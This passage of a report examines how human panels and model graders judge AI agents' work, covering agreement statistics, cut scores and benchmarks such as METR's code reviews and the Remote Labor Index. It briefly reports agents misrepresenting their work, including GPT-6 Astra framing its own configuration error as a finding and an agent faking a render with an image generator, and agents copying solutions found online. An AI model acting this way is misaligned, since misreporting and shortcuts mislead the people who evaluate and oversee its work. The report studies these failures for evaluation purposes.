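| Work sample | Everything the student wrote | One or more products, perhaps with transcripts |
| Score scale | Total marks | Tests passed, checklist items met, or values from pairwise comparisons |
| Level description | What Proficient work shows | What an agent at a capability threshold can do |
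| Panelist | Teachers, other educators, members of the public | People who do, check or buy this kind of work |

The panelist's role is the part of these methods that transfers best to AI agent tasks, because many people already judge this kind of work in their jobs. Software developers regularly decide whether to accept someone else's code, and clients decide whether to pay for a design. Several studies of AI agents have used these decisions as their standard.

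### Code that passes its tests

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, has run two studies in which people reviewed agents' code. The first, *Research Update* (August 2025), used 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model from Anthropic, attempted them without seeing the original developers' tests. It passed those tests 38 percent of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

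The researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand, no more than one per task. None was ready to merge; each needed substantial extra work before the project could adopt it. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, which weakens the contrast with 38 percent. Even if half of all test-passing submissions were ready to merge, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four was.

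| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses in the code | 64% | 50% |

This review is closer to component judgment, although METR calls it holistic. Reviewers marked each of the five problems as present or absent, and a submission counted as ready only if it had none. Under that rule, a working program with thin documentation fails just as a broken one does. METR's estimates of repair time distinguish such cases better. Submissions needed 42 minutes of work on average, and those that had passed the tests needed 26. These are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code.

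In March 2026, METR published a larger study that did use whole-sample judgment. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. The changes came from five models and addressed 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores solutions with automated tests. The maintainers accepted each change or asked for revisions, as they would at work, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

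The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and this time accepted only 68 percent. They thought the human changes were on average about 90 percent of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over small points. METR treats 68 percent as the most that any author could expect and divides the agents' acceptance rates by it. An agent with 34 percent of its changes accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50 percent. Acceptance was about 24 points below the automated score after this adjustment, compared with 35 points before it.

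Those two gaps imply that, averaged over the five models, about 58 percent of the agents' changes passed the tests and the maintainers accepted about 23 percent, or 33 percent after adjustment. But the baseline comes from only 47 changes, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent. The adjusted gap would then be anywhere from 16 to 30 points, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones.

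Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests: the code didn't properly fix the problem, it broke something else, or it was badly written. They accepted only slightly more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of Opus 4's rejected changes passed the tests and failed only on code quality. A panel that recorded only accept or reject would miss that progress, so panels should also record their reasons.

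METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents because missing tests had been their most common failing in the four test-passing submissions of 2025. But the agents got one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't treat the 24-point gap as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do. The changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions, and the maintainers may have recognized some of those versions. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may not hold for current models.

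Epoch AI, a research institute, has tried newer models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the items on Epoch's checklists. Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six models, including those two, still fell short of the standard for employees.

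This is better evidence about current models, but the choice of tasks makes them look worse. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably. If evaluators remove each task once an agent can do it, agents will always appear to fail everything.

### Work that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies whole-sample judgment to a much wider range of work. It has 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, most of them from freelancers who had already done the work. The projects had taken professionals 29 hours on average, and the median was 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's instructions and files and must produce the finished work.

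Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project. They found that a product, especially a design, could satisfy the checklist and still fall below professional standards, much as Wiseman had complained about marking essays by features. They switched to having three evaluators compare the agent's product with the freelancer's and place it in one of three categories:

- It doesn't meet the instructions as well as the freelancer's work, or is so much worse that a reasonable client wouldn't accept it.
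- It meets them as well, and a reasonable client would accept it.
- It also exceeds the freelancer's work in overall quality.

The majority decides each project's category, and the agent's automation rate is the share of projects in the upper two categories. The definitions combine two standards that can conflict: whether a client would accept the work, and whether it is as good as the freelancer's. A client might accept a logo slightly worse than the freelancer's, but it wouldn't clearly belong in either of the first two categories. The standard also varies with the quality of each freelancer's work, whereas a level description is the same for every sample.

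The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025, and rates have risen quickly since. The July 2026 results below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the autumn results come from a ranking by Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, takes the November figure from comparisons that Anthropic published with its new model.

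| Date | Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one project, 51 to 50. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence intervals, but if the 240 projects were a random sample of freelance work, a rate of 41.3 percent would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The jump from 21 to 41 percent is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

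Better models may not account for the whole rise, because the evaluators also gave the agents more resources. At first, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. By July 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Epoch AI, which reviews benchmarks, labels its *Remote Labor Index* page "Not enough info".

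The index also doesn't measure how often its evaluators would accept a second freelancer's work on the same project. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of human work that their own projects had once accepted, and the index's evaluators might likewise reject many of the second freelancers' products. If so, an agent with an automation rate of 41 percent would be closer to human performance than it appears from that rate alone.

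Human evaluators are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built a model grader, an AI model that judges another model's output, and set its strictness to match human verdicts on older models. The grader then produced rates of 17.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 18.8 percent for Opus 4.8. These were two to three times the human figures, although the grader ranked the models in nearly the right order. A grader that can rank agents may therefore still be a poor panelist, because a panelist has to judge whether the work is good enough.

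### The product, with or without its transcript

METR's maintainers and the evaluators for the Remote Labor Index judged products. Their judgments support a claim about the product, such as that a client would accept it, better than a claim that the agent can do such work itself. In METR's 2025 study, the agent sometimes found the original developer's solution online. The researchers went through the runs to find and exclude these cases, but a panelist who saw only the finished code might have rated a copied solution highly.

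Evaluators can detect some shortcuts from the working files, without a transcript. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. The picture looked good, but the agent had made it with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Evaluators could discover this by opening the 3D file.

Other mistakes are harder to spot from the product. Hong and colleagues describe a small experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit for other models too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A panelist who read only the write-up could easily have believed this claim.

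Showing panelists the transcript has drawbacks, though. It reveals that an AI did the work, so evaluators can't hide the author as METR did. It may also change the standard, because panelists may forgive a weak result after a long and careful effort, or mark down a good one after a clumsy start. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of verdicts with and without transcripts, so the size of these effects is unknown.

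A panel could avoid most of the problem by classifying the product first and having someone else check the transcript for copying, outside help or faked results. Evaluators could then report how many products met the standard and how many of those the agent produced fairly. If a level description covers how the agent works, such as whether it notices and corrects its own errors, panelists need the transcript from the start.

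### Many runs or many tasks

Evaluators also have to choose how many products go into a sample, and whether they come from the same task. The choice determines what a panel's classification can support:

| What the panel sees | Claim it could support |
|---|---|
| One product | This product meets the description |
| One product with its transcript | The agent produced it by acceptable means |
| Products from repeated runs of one task | How often the agent does this task well enough |
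| One product from each of several tasks | How well the agent does tasks of this kind |

Students rarely repeat a task, but agents can easily do so, so an examiner might collect many runs of a few tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 programming tasks for Ruby on Rails, a system for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. If each task had three runs, three of the five failures came from the one task it never solved. Running the other 20 tasks again would give little information about how many more tasks the model would fail every time.

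Suppose an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time on half the tasks in a field and 10 percent of the time on the other half, so its average is 50 percent. Evaluators pick n tasks at random and run each one m times. The variance of the success rate they observe is:

variance = V / n + W / (n × m)

V is the variance in success rates between tasks, here 0.16, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task, here 0.09. If a panel has time to read 20 products, evaluators could divide them up in several ways:

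| Tasks | Runs of each | Standard error of the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 41 points |
| 10 | 2 | 14 points |
| 20 | 1 | 11 points |

For a claim about the field, one run on each of 20 tasks is best. Shavelson and colleagues' results for students suggest the same. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) design tests for people working with an AI assistant and count the AI's own randomness as a further source of error. Only repeated runs can measure that randomness.

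Repeated runs are also better for testing whether an agent can do something at all. An agent that succeeds at a task 10 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance of at least one success in 20 runs. That may be enough for someone who can recognize the success and discard the other runs. Evaluators should decide beforehand whether the panel will see a random run or the best of many. If the panel sees the best run, the result describes the combined performance of the agent and a person who can identify its best work.

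The closest match to a student's portfolio would be a set of products from several tasks, which each panelist classifies as a whole. Classifying the set would support a claim about the agent more directly than separate verdicts on each product do, but panelists would need to read the whole set and decide how far good products make up for bad ones.

### Which agent the result describes

An agent's results depend on its tools and instructions, whereas a student has much the same abilities in any exam room. When Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 in two setups, it completed 1.7 percent of the projects by typing commands and 0.8 percent by operating a computer through its screen. Those percentages represent only four projects and two, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself.

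Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, explain why the problem is more serious than ordinary measurement error. Test theory assumes that a student's good and bad luck average out. An AI model's score also shifts in consistent ways with the wording of the task, the model's settings and the surrounding context:

score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

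More runs reduce only the last term. If one wording of the instructions lowers an agent's score by 10 points, a thousand runs with that wording will give a precise score that is 10 points too low. Evaluators can vary the wording and tools as well as the tasks, or limit their claim to the setup they used.

Safeguards raise the same issue. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one model, one of which, Fable, has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. On a hacking task, a panel might see a refusal from Fable and a finished attack from Mythos, and the refusal would be evidence about the safeguards rather than the underlying model's abilities.

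### Finding a score to regress on

Agents' work often has no score that evaluators can trust enough for a Body of Work regression. Automated tests can score code, but in METR's 2025 study, poor documentation and formatting errors were about as common in submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed. A regression of panelists' verdicts on test results would probably have a shallow slope and give an uncertain cut score.

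Checklist scores have a similar weakness. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65 percent may come mostly from the easier items, so it doesn't mean an agent is 65 percent of the way to doing the job. Evaluators also can't simply judge how advanced the work is by how long it takes a person. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as the tasks took people more hours.

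Pairwise comparisons could produce scores for products of a single task, but judges would struggle to compare products of different tasks, such as an animation and a floor plan. The Remote Labor Index uses pairwise comparisons only between two agents' versions of the same project, and it uses them to rate the agents rather than individual products.

Evaluators may not need a cut score. A testing program needs one because it has thousands of students and its panel can read only a few dozen samples. There are far fewer models, so a panel can classify each model's work directly and report the share that meets the standard, as the index does. However, each new model then needs a new panel, which may be stricter or more lenient than the last. Evaluators could check for this by having the new panel also classify some products that an earlier panel classified.

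The small number of models also limits the variety of work samples. Hundreds of runs from one model are still the work of one examinee, and they may share traits such as a fluent style that panelists like. If no model has yet reached a given level, agents can't supply samples from above it. Work by human professionals could fill the gap, though panelists might then learn to recognize human work rather than judge its quality.

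### Uneven agents and long products

Applying the Massachusetts rule against uneven work to agents could leave very little work to judge. The Center for AI Safety notes that agents still can't do some work that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music, yet they finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

A bundle might contain an excellent data analysis and an unusable floor plan. A company that wants to replace an employee who does both would care about the floor plan, while a panel deciding whether an agent is dangerous might care only about the one thing it does extremely well. Evaluators should therefore either specify in the level description whether strength in one area is enough or set separate levels for each kind of task.

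Long products are also slow to judge. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took an average of 11.4 minutes to decide whether a product was acceptable, with a suggested maximum of 20. That is enough time to reject a corrupt file, or an 8-second video when the client asked for 8 minutes. About 18 percent of early agents' products had corrupt files and 36 percent were incomplete. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less as products become more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and longer reviews to counter this.

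A panelist who spent 11.4 minutes on each product could read 30 of them, the number in the Massachusetts range-finding folder, in under six hours. If each product took a day, the same folder would take each panelist six working weeks, and a panel of 16 would need 480 person-days. Organizers would be tempted to shorten the products, despite the problems this caused with students' portfolios, or to have a model summarize the transcripts.

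### When a direct check is enough

For some tasks, evaluators can check success without human judgment. An agent told to take over a test network either gains control of it or doesn't, and software can check every step of a formal proof. Anthropic reports that its November models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Having a panel of mathematicians sort such proofs into levels would not help determine whether they are correct.

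Other tasks have a natural scale, such as speed. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight. This measures people working with AI rather than agents alone, but an agent's program can be timed in the same way. Someone still has to decide how large a speed-up matters, and reading more of the code wouldn't settle that.

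Even with a direct check, experts may have to judge whether a test network resembles a real one, or whether the agent succeeded through a flaw in the test. They may also be useful when an agent fails. An agent stopped at the first step and one stopped just short of taking control of the network both score zero, but a panel reading their transcripts could easily tell them apart.

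## How far judges of AI agents' work agree

When evaluators can't check an agent's work directly, the result depends on who judges it. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report how often judges agree, but some compare two people, some a person with a model grader, and some model graders with each other. They also use different measures, so similar figures can mean quite different things.

### High agreement with a low kappa

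Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which two judges give the same verdict. Kappa, the measure used above for the 2011 writing panels, corrects this for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. In this invented example, two judges give verdicts on 100 outputs, once when about half are good enough and once when nearly all are:

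| | Half pass | Nearly all pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges pass it | 45 | 88 |
| Both judges fail it | 45 | 2 |
| Only the first judge passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second judge passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the right-hand column, each judge passes 93 percent of the outputs. Two judges voting at random at that rate would both pass 86.5 percent of the outputs and both fail 0.5 percent, so they would agree on 87 percent. The low kappa reflects a real problem, because the second judge fails only two of the seven outputs that the first judge fails.

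When nearly all outputs fail, as they often do when agents attempt hard tasks, two gradings will usually agree by chance. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) had a model grader mark 90 workbooks three times each. Two gradings of the same workbook disagreed on whether it passed only 1.5 percent of the time. But few workbooks passed, and the best agent passed only 16 percent of the benchmark's tasks. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.92 if 10 percent of the 90 workbooks passed, but 0.24 if 1 percent did.

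### Experts comparing whole deliverables

Experts judged complete pieces of work in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in fields from law and nursing to retail and manufacturing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a professional's deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

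For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and files and ranked two or more unlabeled deliverables. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The experts could sometimes have guessed which deliverables came from an AI, because those from OpenAI's models often contained em dashes, Claude's were often written in the first person, and Grok's occasionally mentioned Grok by name.

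An expert's verdict counts as 1 for preferring the model's deliverable, 0 for preferring the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. If H₁ and H₂ are two experts' verdicts on the same attempt, then:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

A pair of experts scores 1 if they have the same preference, 0 if they have opposite preferences, and 0.5 if one has a preference and the other calls a tie. Agreement averaged 70.8 percent between experts and 65.7 percent between experts and a model grader based on GPT-5.

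Chance accounts for much of both figures, so the 5-point gap between them is larger than it looks. Under this formula, two judges who vote at random in the same proportions agree at least 50 percent of the time. The experts were at most 21 points above chance, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 or less. If chance agreement was also 50 percent for the grader, the grader was 16 points above chance, with a kappa of 0.31. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa less suitable here because the verdicts have three ordered values. A linearly weighted kappa would suit such verdicts, though, because it also gives half credit when one judge votes for a tie and the other states a preference.

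Chance may also explain part of their finding that judges agree most about weaker models, which they attribute to weak work being easier to tell from a professional's. GPT-4o's deliverables beat the human ones only 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for GPT-5. If we ignore ties, judges voting randomly at those rates would agree 78 percent of the time about GPT-4o and 52 percent about GPT-5, even if both models' work were equally hard to judge. These models are now old, and experts may agree less often about newer ones whose work is closer to a professional's.

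A model's deliverable can also be usable even when an expert prefers the human one. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. They rated about 29 percent as bad or worse, including 3 percent as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. They rated about 48 percent as acceptable but weaker than the human version, and in the remaining 23 percent of ratings, the expert thought the model's deliverable was better. A panel asked whether work is fit for use would therefore pass many deliverables that lose to a professional's. The re-rating wasn't fully independent, because the form described a preference for the model as disagreement with the first expert, which probably revealed the first verdict to the new experts.

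### Verdicts on whole tasks and on their parts

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) found slightly more disagreement about individual checklist items than about whole tasks, although judging one item at a time should leave less room for disagreement. The study gave agents 133 tasks, such as booking a restaurant and telling colleagues about it, on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. Four people and a model grader, GPT-5.4 Mini, graded 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. They decided whether each run had succeeded and whether it met each item on a checklist, which had about eight items per task.

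Each person graded a different set of runs, so every kappa compares one person with the model. The study can't be used to estimate how often two people would have agreed.

| Person | Runs | Disagreements with the grader about whole tasks | Kappa, whole tasks | Items | Kappa, items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | 8 | 0.64 | 397 | 0.72 |
| B | 28 | 2 | 0.84 | 248 | 0.67 |
| C | 27 | 1 | 0.92 | 232 | 0.67 |
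| D | 26 | 3 | 0.77 | 217 | 0.69 |

Jang and colleagues suggest that people are more consistent about items than about whole tasks, because the kappas for items are closer together. But the wide range for whole tasks comes from only 14 disagreements with the grader, of which A had eight and C had one. If all four people had disagreed at the same rate, A would have had about five and C about three, so the actual counts could easily be due to chance. The kappas for items are based on far more verdicts, so they would vary less even if people were equally consistent about both.

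Over all the runs, kappa was 0.77 for whole tasks and 0.69 for items. Jang and colleagues attribute the lower figure to most items being satisfied, which raises chance agreement. But chance agreement was about 53 percent for whole tasks and 56 percent for items, and that difference explains only about a quarter of the gap in kappa. Another possible reason is that many whole-task failures were obvious, while some checklist items took interpretation. When the leading models had extra information about what was on the screen, about half of their failures were runs that used up the 50-step limit. On the checklist, the people and the grader never disagreed about whether the agent had tapped or selected something, but they disagreed on 15 percent of the items about what it had reported.

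*SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares two people's judgments of the same agents' work. The benchmark gives agents early design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes and asks them to find the flaws and suggest fixes. Graders mark the responses against checklists drawn from the problems that each project's own experts raised when reviewing the proposal. Two people independently marked 852 items across 28 agents' responses and agreed on 89.6 percent, with a kappa of 0.75. A single judgment by a model grader agreed with a person's 89.9 percent of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.74.

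On this task, the grader agreed with a person about as well as a second person did. But the task was narrow, because the projects' experts had already decided what was wrong with each design and the reviewers only had to decide whether a response made the same point. An agent gets no credit for finding a serious flaw that the experts missed. Nobody had to decide whether a response was good enough as a whole, which a standard-setting panel would have to do.

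Better scoring criteria may help model graders agree with each other. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had agents turn design files into working web pages, and three model graders scored how well the agents had worked. On the same 92 runs, the average kappa between graders was 0.46 with criteria written by a model and 0.60 with criteria written by experienced engineers. Gupta and Chandwani credit the engineers' expertise, but the engineers' set also had four criteria instead of eight, and those four may have covered things that are easier to judge.

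Their kappa also penalizes small disagreements less than the others do, because it weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On the graders' scale of 1 to 5, a one-point difference counts only a sixteenth as much as a difference between 1 and 5. Even so, the kappa between the graders and the one human expert who also rated the outputs was close to zero on individual runs, at 0.08 for the finished pages and 0.06 for the way the agent had worked. With one expert, we can't tell whether the graders or the expert was unusual.

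The expert and the graders agreed that one of the three agents was the weakest. Grading errors on single runs can average out when evaluators compare agents, so a correct ranking is poor evidence that a grader judged each run correctly.

### What model graders get wrong

An overall agreement figure can hide how often a grader passes bad work, which is what matters most to an evaluator. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 16 analyses of microscope images from published biology studies. A model grader, Claude Sonnet 5, marked how each agent had carried out and documented its analysis. An expert cell biologist marked 20 of the same runs without seeing the grader's decisions.

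The grader and the expert agreed on 87 percent of 922 items, with a kappa of 0.67. But the grader passed 27 percent of the items the expert failed, and failed 7 percent of those the expert passed. These errors nearly canceled out, so the grader's pass rate was only 2 percentage points above the expert's.

The grader's errors wouldn't cancel out for every agent. If the error rates stayed the same, the grader would pass about 53 percent of the items for a weak agent that satisfied 40 percent, and about 90 percent for a strong agent that satisfied 95 percent. The gap between the two agents would shrink from 55 points to 37. Evaluators who know both error rates can correct for this, but only if the rates also apply to the agent they are testing.

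People and a grader may agree less on one agent's runs than on another's. In the iPhone study, kappa between them fell from 0.77 on Claude Opus 4.6's runs to 0.60 on GPT-5.4 Mini's and 0.49 on Gemini 3 Flash's. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the latter two agents had only 32 runs each and, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge, the people marking those runs had not been calibrated in the same way.

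The spreadsheet grader, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, did better, matching 96.4 percent of 1,152 expert verdicts. The experts gave these verdicts after inspecting 12 agent-built workbooks next to correct solutions. The grader missed 11.1 percent of the faults the experts found and reported a fault in 1.8 percent of the cases where they found none. These error rates imply a kappa of about 0.88.

Poeltl and colleagues also tested the grader on workbooks in which they had planted a clear fault, and it missed the fault in only 3.4 percent of them. Its miss rate on real work was about three times as high. A grader that does well on clear examples may still misjudge the borderline work that matters most for a cut score.

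Model graders also differ in strictness, as panelists do. Jang and colleagues had six models grade the same 128 runs. The strictest, GPT-5.4, passed 20 percent, and the most lenient, GPT-5.4 Mini, passed 39 percent. People had passed 35 percent. GPT-5.4 agreed with people less often than GPT-5.4 Mini did, so a more capable model isn't always a better grader.

Evaluators can adjust an automated grader to agree better with people. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) did this for coding tasks based on real users' requests. Two people independently scored each result from 0 to 2 on 11 aspects of quality, and a third read their scores and reasons before settling on a final score. The grader's scores didn't match these well enough at first, so the researchers rewrote its instructions over several rounds while keeping the human scores fixed. On several of the 11 aspects, the grader then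 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. A fair test of the adjusted grader needs work that wasn't used in the adjustment, because instructions rewritten to fix particular disagreements may not help with new ones.

Agreement among models can't replace such a test. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.81 between four model graders' scores for how agents worked. The graders therefore ranked runs similarly, but they could still differ in strictness, and all four could be rewarding the same irrelevant feature.

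Verdicts that agree with an expert's can still be wrong. The microscope tasks had known answers, so Pan and colleagues could compare the expert's marks for the agents' methods with the accuracy of the agents' results. Over the 20 runs, the correlation was −0.03. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the grader's marks also predicted accuracy poorly over many more runs. An agent can choose a sensible method, document it well and still report a wrong number, and a panel reading its work might not notice.

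### Comparison with panels judging students' work

Only two of these comparisons are between people:

| Who was compared | What they judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Which deliverable is better | 71% | 0.42 at most |
| Two people (Hamblin and colleagues) | Checklist items | 90% | 0.75 |
| Model and person (Hamblin and colleagues) | Checklist items | 90% | 0.74 |
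| Model and person (Jang and colleagues) | Whole tasks | 89% | 0.77 |
| Model and person (Jang and colleagues) | Checklist items | 86% | 0.69 |
| Model and expert (Pan and colleagues) | Checklist items | 87% | 0.67 |
| Model and experts (Poeltl and colleagues) | Checklist items | 96% | about 0.88 |

The GDPval experts' task was the most like a panelist's, because they judged a whole piece of work without a checklist. Their agreement is close to that of the 2011 writing panels, whose first-round kappas were 0.36 and 0.38. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the writing panelists chose among four levels and the GDPval experts compared two deliverables. But nothing in them suggests that professionals agree much better about AI agents' work than teachers and other panelists do about students' essays. Software maintainers weren't very consistent either, and accepted only 68 percent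 of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted before.

The higher figures come from judges who answered specific questions. The same pattern appears in educational research. Shavelson and colleagues found that the choice of rater made almost no difference to scores when raters followed detailed scoring guides, while Diederich's readers, who had no guide, barely agreed. This suggests that agreement depends more on how much judges must decide for themselves than on whether a student or an AI did the work. A kappa of 0.75 on checklist items is therefore a poor predictor of how well a panel would agree on whether an agent's work as a whole meets a description.

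### Why modest agreement can still give a stable cut score

Agreement figures measure how closely two judges agree on the same output, while the standard error of a cut score estimates how much a panel's average would change if other people took part. A panel can have low agreement between judges and still have a small standard error.

Suppose the outputs have quality scores with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Each panelist passes everything above a personal cut score, and these cut scores also have a mean of 50, with a standard deviation of 8. If both are normally distributed, two random panelists agree on about 71 percent of the outputs (a kappa of 0.42), which is about as well as the GDPval experts agreed. Yet the average cut score of 16 panelists has a standard error of only 2 points (8/√16).

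Now suppose the organizers choose outputs that vary more in quality, with a standard deviation of 30:

| Standard deviation of output quality | Agreement | Kappa | Standard error, 16 panelists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 0.42 | 2 points |
| 30 | 88% | 0.77 | 2 points |

The same panelists agree more often because fewer outputs fall between their personal cut scores, but a new panel's average cut score would vary just as much as before. Real panelists are also inconsistent from one output to the next, which would lower agreement and raise the standard error somewhat.

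Averaging the panelists' cut scores removes only the differences between panelists. If neat formatting leads all of them to accept work that is 5 points weaker than they intend, the average cut score will be 45 instead of 50. With 64 panelists, the standard error falls to 1 point, but the cut score is still 5 points too low. The panelists would agree with each other about as often as before, so neither the standard error nor the agreement rate would reveal the problem.

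Shared errors are a particular risk with model graders. Hamblin and colleagues took three judgments from each of three models. Pairs of these nine judgments agreed 94 percent of the time, more often than the models agreed with people. If each of the nine were right 90 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong on about 0.1 percent of items. But on the 763 items where the two human graders agreed, the majority of the nine disagreed with them 4.2 percent of the time. Some items evidently led several model graders to make the same mistake.

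The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate for numerical scores. If k graders' errors each have variance σ² and correlate at ρ, the variance of their average is:

variance = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

If nine graders' errors each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average error is 0.56σ², about what two independent graders would give. Adding more graders with the same correlation can't bring it below 0.5σ². Grading the same output many times with one model therefore gives a very stable average, but that average may still be wrong because the grades can share the same error.

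### The missing experiment

None of these studies had two independent panels set a cut score on the same agent outputs. Their agreement figures don't show how much the panelists' personal cut scores would vary or whether another panel would share the first one's biases. The writing panels in the 2011 study agreed fairly well within each meeting, but their cut scores differed by more than 40 points between the pilot and the final panels.

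As with a school test, organizers would need to train two panels separately and have both classify the same outputs. They could also have a model grader classify those outputs, then check whether its cut score is closer to either panel's than the two panels' cut scores are to each other.

In a study by Patwardhan and colleagues, experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's deliverable when they first saw a task. At that rate, each panelist would need about 55 hours to assess 30 outputs, and two panels of 16 would need about 1,740 hours in total. The study uses median wages to calculate a cost of $86 per review, which would bring the total to about $83,000. Experienced professionals would probably charge more.

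A cheaper first step would be to have a few experts classify the same outputs twice, several weeks apart. If many of their verdicts changed, organizers would know that some of the disagreement between panelists comes from individual inconsistency rather than different standards. Clearer descriptions and more practice might then help more than additional panelists. Evaluators could also report agreement separately for outputs near the cut score, since high agreement about obviously good and bad work doesn't help to place the cut score.

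## From classified outputs to a decision about a capability threshold

AI developers make a capability determination for each major model they release. They usually rely on a mix of test scores, staff reports and the judgment of a few people who have read all the evidence. *The Claude Fable*, Instantwiki's unofficial summary of Anthropic's documents, describes the company's process. Experts collect results from benchmarks, trials and outside tests and write up their findings. Colleagues comment, and then one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decides.

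Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends a rating to the company's leadership. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* add an alert threshold on early-warning tests. A model that reaches the alert threshold may be close to the capability threshold, so the company examines the model more closely instead of deciding from the score alone.

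### What test scores can settle

Test scores are most useful for ruling a capability out. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation, so Anthropic determined that Sonnet 5 didn't cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. That reasoning holds only if Mythos 5 was below the threshold, and test scores hadn't established this. In June 2026, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to what the model could do.

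METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model had chosen poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. The determination for Sonnet 5 therefore depends on people's judgment of this stronger model, not only on a comparison of scores.

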